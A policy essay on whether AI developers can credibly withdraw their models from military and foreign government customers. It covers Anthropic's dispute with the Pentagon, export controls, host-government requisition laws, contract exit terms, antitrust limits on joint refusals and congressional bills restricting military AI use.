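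The order's doubtful legal basis made little practical difference. Anthropic publicly disagreed with the order but obeyed it the same evening. A foreign customer should therefore expect the developer to comply first and make any argument later.

The law is much clearer about the weights. Rozenshtein considers them the best fit for export controls because they are the technology itself. The government therefore has a stronger legal case for stopping a developer from sending a copy abroad than for cutting off a hosted model. In practice, the government can do either within hours, but it cannot recall a copy that is already abroad.

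### Stolen tractors and chip machines

Manufacturers can also disable some physical equipment from abroad. In spring 2022 Russian troops took 27 pieces of John Deere farm machinery from a dealer in occupied Melitopol and sent some of it to Chechnya, more than 1,100 kilometres away. The thieves could not start the combine harvesters because somebody had locked them remotely. CNN, which reported the case, quoted a source who thought the thieves could still sell the machines for parts.

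In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that the Dutch company ASML could remotely disable its most advanced chip-making machines in Taiwan if China invaded. ASML had reportedly assured the Dutch government of this. ASML is the only company that makes these machines, and they need regular maintenance, so an invader would have trouble running them for long even without a remote lock.

In both cases the lock was meant to stop a thief or an invader, not the customer. A military might accept a similar lock on a model it feared losing to the enemy, but it would have to trust the developer's home government never to use the lock against the military itself.

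### What a host government can do

A customer can go to its local courts, as Nayara did. This works best against a supplier with offices, staff and many customers in the country, because a judge can fine the local company. It is much less useful when the developer's home government has ordered the withdrawal. A judge in Paris might order Anthropic to restore a service that Washington had banned, but Anthropic's executives live in the United States and would most likely obey Washington. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) says that businesses and governments in allied countries had no contractual remedy when they lost Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

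A government can also requisition a data centre on its own territory. Article L2212-1 of France's Defence Code, which parliament rewrote in 2023, lets the cabinet requisition people, companies, goods and services to meet a threat to the country's territory or to activities essential to the life of the nation. The threat need only be foreseeable, so France does not have to be at war. French officials could presumably take over an American cloud company's data centre near Paris and order its staff to keep the machines running.

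India's Telecommunications Act of 2023 is narrower. Section 21 lets the central government take over the control and management of a telecommunications network in the event of war or for national security. This would clearly apply to the cables and satellite links that connect users to a model. It is less clear whether it would apply to a data centre that runs the model, because the Act covers the transmission of messages rather than the computing that produces replies.

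Under either law, officials might seize a data center and find no model they can run. The developer may serve French or Indian users from another country, or its engineers abroad may erase the weights before officials arrive. As in an American seizure, encrypted weights would be useless without the keys.

A customer is safer if, before signing the contract, it demands a local copy of the model, the serving software, and a licence that the developer does not have to keep renewing from abroad.

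A developer has good reasons to hesitate before giving a foreign government a copy of its model's weights. That government's staff could study the weights or lose them to a spy, and the developer would have to rely on a foreign court for compensation. American officials might object too. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the Biden administration's export controls on the weights of advanced models, but the June letter shows that the department can impose a new licence requirement on a particular company overnight. A customer therefore needs its copy before relations deteriorate.

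### How local copies and open weights change the answer

| Where the foreign customer's model runs | What the developer or its home government can stop | What the host government can do |
|---|---|---|
| On the developer's servers abroad | The whole service, within hours | Negotiate |
| In a foreign company's data centre inside the customer's country | Usually the whole service, through remote access | Take over the data centre, if it can unlock the weights |
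| On the customer's own machines, with no renewable licence | New versions and engineers' help | Keep running the copy |
| Anywhere, from openly released weights | The publication of later versions | Run, copy and retrain the model |

A foreign customer with a local copy of the model has less to fear from the developer or the US government. If the June directive had applied to a static copy inside a European defence ministry, the ministry could have kept using it while Anthropic's foreign employees lost access.

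Open weights give a customer more protection against withdrawal, because the customer doesn't need the developer's agreement to obtain them. But the best open models have been Chinese and less capable than the leading closed ones. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a joint British and American assessment in July 2026 of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. The assessors had turned off some of the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not have had the full advantage over Kimi K3.

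An open model may already be good enough for a military that mostly needs summaries and translations. The German Marshall Fund also cites reports that Chinese models can do most of what Fable 5 does, and American export controls on Fable 5 do not restrict the supply of Chinese models. However, the Chinese government could stop a company from publishing its next model. A European army would also have to make sure that a Chinese model had no hidden behaviour, and the United States might be less willing to share intelligence with an ally that used one.

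European politicians would prefer a European model. After the June order, French leaders called for faster support for Mistral, the main European developer. European security services had already begun to move away from some American suppliers. France's domestic intelligence agency announced in June that it was replacing Palantir with a French company, ChapsVision, and its German counterpart has also changed vendors.

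Few countries can afford to build their own replacements for the leading models. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that the cost of training these models multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year, and that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power for developing and running them. They recommend that smaller countries focus on owning the machines that run a model, and obtain the models through guaranteed access agreements and open weights. A country that did this would still depend on foreigners for its next model, but it would have months or years to find one instead of hours.

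## How to judge an exit promise, and how to strengthen one

Developers make much the same promise to customers at home and abroad, and to their staff and investors. They say they will withdraw their model from a customer that misuses it. Most people who hear this promise cannot see the contract or the network, but they can test the promise by asking for evidence in a fixed order, starting with the facts that are hardest to dispute.

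### Five steps for an assessor

The evasive answers in this table are invented examples of a common type.

| Step | Input it estimates | Evidence that answers it | An evasive answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Locate every copy of the model | a, the developer's ability to stop it | A list of every network and device with the weights, and of who holds the keys and administrator accounts | "We retain full control of our technology." |
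| 2. Read the termination and continuity terms | w, its willingness, and s, the chance that the withdrawal survives a government's override | The signed clauses, including those in any middleman's contract | "We can leave if our terms are broken." |
| 3. Identify the orders that a government could issue | s | A legal memo on each statute, with what it covers and how fast it works | "We would fight any unlawful order." |
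| 4. Estimate the replacement time | L, the customer's loss | A timed trial in which another model does real work | "Our system works with any model." |
| 5. Look for past conduct | w | A case in which the company lost money by refusing a similar customer | "Safety is at the heart of everything we do." |

The assessor lists the copies first because a developer can't credibly threaten to shut down a copy that only the customer can stop. The list should include backups, copies in contractors' test systems and old versions that the customer keeps in case a new one fails. For each copy, the assessor can ask how the developer would stop it tomorrow and who else would have to agree. A good answer includes a specific account and a specific person. Anthropic gave a clear answer about its classified copies when it said in a sworn statement that it could not stop them.

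The assessor should check the contract for continuity terms, which oblige the developer to keep serving the customer during a dispute or handover. The contract should also specify who decides whether the customer has broken a restriction, and how the developer would find out.

Published extracts are a poor substitute for the whole contract. In *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System*, Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) left open whether OpenAI's published restrictions were as strong as the company said. A company that publishes its red lines but not its termination clause has not completed this step.

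For the third step, the memo should cover orders to supply, seizure, exclusion and export controls, and state what the company would do on the day each order arrived. A promise to go to court doesn't answer that question, because a company can obey an order while it sues. Anthropic obeyed the export directive of June 2026 within hours, although it disagreed. A new war or an expiring statute can also make the memo out of date overnight.

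It is better to measure replacement time than to ask either side for an estimate, because the customer may understate it to look independent and the developer may overstate it to look indispensable. One unit could do a week of its normal work on a second model while somebody counts the tasks that fail. Wei and Shu argue that a military should also plan a "degraded mode", a way to carry on when a model is unavailable. If the staff have practised this, L is smaller than the replacement time alone suggests.

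Past conduct is the hardest evidence to interpret. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) describes Anthropic's refusal in February as the company's most consequential decision, but leaves open whether it reflected real commitment, commercial positioning or an attempt to reach a compromise. Anthropic lost enough by refusing that the decision counts as some evidence, whatever the motive. But it refused to sign a new term, which is different from stopping a service that soldiers are using. Endrias and Rozenshtein also report Anthropic's statement that the two restrictions had not affected any government mission. If so, Anthropic had never had to decide how to respond to a breach, and its record provides little evidence of what it would do.

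The assessor should look for promises the company has weakened as well as those it has kept. Opinio Juris' *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* (2026) points out that Anthropic had pledged to stop training new models until it could guarantee safety measures in advance. It replaced that policy with a looser one on February 24, the day of Hegseth's ultimatum. The timing doesn't prove that the Pentagon caused the change, and Anthropic kept its two military restrictions. But the episode shows that a company can keep one promise while revising another, so the assessor should give evidence about the particular promise much more weight than a general reputation for principle.

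### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a defence ministry would gain 15 units from a use that the model's developer forbids, so G is 15. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| What the developer threatens | a | w | s | P | L | P × L | Does it deter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To cut off a model on its own servers | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.19 | 100 | 19 | Yes |
| The same, but a second supplier is ready | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.19 | 50 | 9.5 | No |
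| To shut down an air-gapped copy | 0 | Any | Any | 0 | 100 | 0 | No |
| To withhold the next version | 1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.42 | 30 | 12.6 | No |

The developer is more than twice as likely to succeed in withholding the next version as in cutting off the service, but the ministry would lose too little without the next version for the threat to withhold it to work. That threat would start to work if the loss rose from 30 to about 36, for example because the next version was unusually good.

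Only the threat to cut off the hosted model deters, and it does so narrowly. If s falls by 0.1, to 0.3, the expected loss drops to 14.25 and the threat fails. The same fall in w would reduce the loss to 15.2, which is just enough to deter, and in a to 17. The government's power to override the developer therefore matters most here. Because the three chances are multiplied together, a change of a given size has the most effect when it is made to the smallest, so an assessor should spend the most time on whichever looks lowest. The threat also fails if the customer's loss, L, drops below about 79.

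Making the customer more dependent strengthens a developer's threat only if s falls by a smaller proportion than L rises. Suppose L rises from 100 to 150, but the government now needs the model so badly that s halves to 0.2. The expected loss then falls to 14.25, and the threat no longer deters the government.

Real estimates will also be much rougher than these. If w could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7 and s from 0.2 to 0.6, the expected loss from a cut-off could be as low as 5.7 or as high as 39.9, so the threat might or might not deter a use worth 15. Even a large enough threat fails if the ministry can exclude the developer for less than 15.

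### Terms in a single contract

In a staged withdrawal, the contract sets out in advance how the developer would leave. For example, it might let the developer give written notice of a suspected breach, stop supplying new versions after 30 days, end the disputed function after 90 days and the whole service after 180. The customer would lose less than in a sudden cut-off, but executives would find it easier to begin, and a judge would have less reason to stop it. If L falls to 50 while w rises to 0.8 and s to 0.7, the expected loss is 26.6, compared with 19 for the sudden cut-off. If the notice is so long that L falls to 20, the expected loss is 10.6.

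The main drawback of staged withdrawal is that the forbidden use can continue for weeks or months. The standard disputes clause in American procurement contracts is also an obstacle, since it usually obliges the supplier to keep working during a dispute. An other transaction agreement is a better place for a withdrawal timetable. The developer should also get the government's consent to each stage when it signs, because the presidential memorandum of June 2026 reportedly requires approval before a vendor disables a model that troops depend on.

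The nearest precedents are only partial. Hegseth gave the Pentagon six months to phase out Claude, but in that case the customer chose to leave. Microsoft ended some services to Israel's defence ministry in 2025 and kept others, which resembles one stage of a longer withdrawal.

A developer can also refuse deployments it could not leave, such as air-gapped networks and drones. OpenAI's cloud-only agreement is the main example. Refusing these deployments keeps the developer well able to withdraw from the work it does accept. But it gives up revenue, and the military may buy a less restricted model for its most sensitive work. No procurement rule forces a company to bid for a contract, but if it already sells the same model to others, an order under the Defense Production Act might force it to accept one.

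Short renewable terms let the developer leave without breaking a contract. If a breach comes to light at a random point in a one-year term, the developer waits an average of six months before it can decline to renew. With a three-month term, the average wait is about six weeks. Short terms help only if the government has no option to extend the contract. But frequent renewals also give the customer more chances to demand new terms, and a military will hesitate to build important systems around a supplier that might leave within months. Google left Project Maven by declining to renew its contract, although it had not planned the contract as a means of exit.

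A neutral arbiter could decide whether a breach had occurred. At present each side judges its own case, and DefenseScoop (2026) notes that traditional government contracts are not designed to settle disputes over basic rules. A developer that left after an independent finding of breach would look less like a company overruling a general, so both w and s should rise.

Large construction projects offer a model for resolving disputes. The standard contracts of FIDIC, an international federation of consulting engineers, give a dispute board 84 days to decide, and both sides must obey its decision unless a later settlement or arbitration changes it. A military would need a much faster board, and the board's members would need security clearances, which the military itself would probably have to grant.

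American agencies can agree to binding arbitration under 5 U.S.C. § 575, but an agency must first issue guidance in consultation with the Attorney General, and each agreement must cap the award. Under a related section, agencies must consider avoiding arbitration when a dispute raises significant questions of government policy, as a dispute over withdrawing a model would. An advisory finding would be easier to obtain, and although it would not bind the Pentagon, the developer could show it to a court.

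### Promises that bind the company

A public commitment is easy to make, and it puts the company's reputation at risk only if outsiders can tell what it covers. They can easily misjudge the scope of Anthropic's published constitution, which the company uses to train Claude's values. It instructs Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. But *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) points out that the constitution covers only the mainline models available to the public, not those Anthropic supplies to the Pentagon. A useful commitment would name the military products it applies to, define the forbidden uses and require public notice before any change.

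A developer that was not free to announce a breach could hint at it by borrowing a method from internet companies. Some have regularly published a statement that they had received no secret government orders, so that readers would notice if it disappeared. Reddit dropped its statement in 2016. An AI developer could state every quarter that it knew of no breach of its military restrictions. If a breach were classified, however, dropping the statement might expose the developer's staff to prosecution. A developer that could not see activity on the network could also truthfully keep repeating the statement while the military violated the restrictions.

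A company can give the decision to leave to a governance body instead of the managers who would lose most by leaving. For example, its rules could make every military contract lapse unless outside directors vote to renew it. The directors would need security clearances to hear about classified uses, and they would still have to obey a government order.

An advisory body has much less power. In 2022, an ethics board of outside experts at Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, voted 8 to 4 against a limited police trial of Taser drones. A few weeks later, Axon announced a plan to put such drones in schools anyway. The company paused the project only after nine board members resigned. In 2023, Anthropic created a body with more formal power, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its trustees elect some of the company's directors, which gives them only indirect influence over a single contract.

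### Common terms across developers

If every capable developer refused the same uses, the customer could not escape a restriction by changing supplier. In the worked example, a second supplier cuts the expected loss from 19 to 9.5, and it would return to 19 if both suppliers refused the same uses. But a government with no willing supplier would try harder to compel supply. If s then fell from 0.4 to 0.2, the expected loss would drop back to 9.5, cancelling the gain from refusing together.

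An agreement between competitors to refuse certain work could also break American antitrust law. In 1983, lawyers who defended poor people in criminal cases in Washington, D.C., stopped taking new cases until the city raised their pay. The Supreme Court ruled in 1990 that this was an illegal boycott. AI developers would have a better argument, because they would be turning down money instead of asking for more. But in 1978 the Court rejected an engineers' society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended as a way to keep buildings safe. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* says that a coordinated limit on releasing models could be "per se" illegal, meaning a court would not consider its benefits, and that public safety arguments do badly even when courts do consider benefits.

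Fear of antitrust law already keeps developers from cooperating on less controversial matters. The same article quotes the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, who testified that antitrust concerns had kept its members from discussing how to counter Chinese companies' copying of their models. If they will not discuss that, they are unlikely to negotiate a joint position against the Pentagon. A joint position among members would also leave out Elon Musk's AI company, which supplies the Pentagon but does not belong to the forum.

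In July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would relax these rules. Google endorsed the bill (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). Senators also pursued a narrow exemption through the annual defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026).

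The Schiff–Banks bill would let companies agree to delay or limit the deployment and use of AI, but only to reduce six listed security risks. These include theft by China and other named countries, help with biological or nuclear weapons, serious damage to critical infrastructure, and AI that its overseers can no longer control. Domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons are not on the list. A developer might argue that the item on loss of control covers a model on a network the developer cannot reach. That argument would be weak, because the item is about AI that reduces people's ability to control it, and on an air-gapped network it is the customer's security arrangements that reduce the developer's control.

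The bill has another drawback for developers that want to restrict a government customer. They would have to describe the planned limit to the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division before acting, which would give the customer's own government advance warning. The Attorney General could then ask a court to stop the agreement if it was likely to increase the listed risks overall.

Each developer can more safely adopt similar terms without an agreement, although any of them can then drop the terms to win a contract. Developers can also lobby Congress together, which antitrust law generally allows.

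### Limits written by Congress

A law against a particular use would strengthen an exit promise. An "any lawful use" clause would no longer cover that use, so the developer could treat the use as a breach. A court would be unlikely to order a company to help with it. Officials would also risk punishment or scandal, which would lower G. If G in the example fell from 15 to 9, even the weak threats worth 9.5 and 12.6 would deter. The law would also apply to every supplier, so developers would not need an agreement with each other that might be illegal.

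Several senators introduced such bills in 2026. The U.S. Senate's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026), which Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced in March, would forbid the Pentagon to use AI in three ways:

1. To launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.
2. To monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States without an individual legal basis, wherever the data came from.
3. To use lethal force through autonomous weapons "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision".

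The wording on data would cover personal information that the government buys from companies. The Secretary could waive the third ban for a weapon system for up to a year at a time. To do so, he would have to certify to Congress that extraordinary circumstances required the waiver and that the system went against its commander's intent no more often than trained human operators did.

Much of this has reached the defence bill for 2027. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft on June 10, and Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) found that it forbids the same three kinds of use but omits Slotkin's waiver. Slotkin told NOTUS, in *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*, that inclusion in the base text was a sign of bipartisan agreement. But Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*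 (2026) describes the draft's protections against domestic surveillance as less specific than those in other Democratic senators' bills.

The House version would do much less. It would require the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons and set up a programme for reporting faults in AI systems. On October 22, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include strong limits.

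Even under the Senate's text, officials would decide in most cases how much human judgment is appropriate. The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" comes from the Pentagon's directive, which never clearly defined it. The committee's draft adds detail, including a requirement that people can supervise a weapon and stop it, but a developer with a stricter view would still have to keep its own restriction in the contract.

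Just Security found five kinds of safeguard in the senators' bills, but none gives a supplier the right to leave or protects one that refuses work. A bipartisan Senate bill from October deals with suppliers more directly. It would have the Pentagon create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). Reporting might reveal some breaches, depending on who had to report what to whom.

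### Whether a supplier should limit an elected government

The main objection to strengthening exit promises is that an elected government should decide how its armed forces fight. Emil Michael called Anthropic's position "undemocratic", according to Lawfare, and said the Pentagon would not "let any one company dictate a new set of policies" beyond what Congress had passed. An essay in Small Wars Journal objects that a company's board and its founder's conscience can set the rules for some of the most consequential technology in history.

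One reply is that a supplier can decline work without deciding anyone's policy, because the government can buy from another company, use an open model or build its own. But Endrias and Rozenshtein accept that a vendor able to restrict uses during an operation creates a single point of failure. The reply therefore works well for a developer that turns down a new contract or leaves in stages, but badly for one that cuts off a model during a battle.

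It also depends on the government being able to get a good enough model from another company. When only one or two companies make one, a refusal comes closer to a veto, and closer still if they all adopt common terms. Such terms would make the threat hardest to escape but would also be the hardest to defend in a democracy.

The other reply is that Congress could write the limits itself. Rozenshtein (2026), in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, argued a week before the February deadline that the deeper problem was setting rules through ad hoc haggling. American policy on military AI relied largely on the Pentagon's own general guidance, as DefenseScoop observed, so keeping companies out of the decision mostly left it to the department. Michael's position assumes instead that Congress has already made the important choices.

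If Congress debated autonomous weapons and voted to allow them, a developer could still decline to help build them, but it would have a much weaker claim to be protecting the public from officials who had never asked for permission. The objection that a developer is overriding an elected government has no force when the customer is an unelected one.
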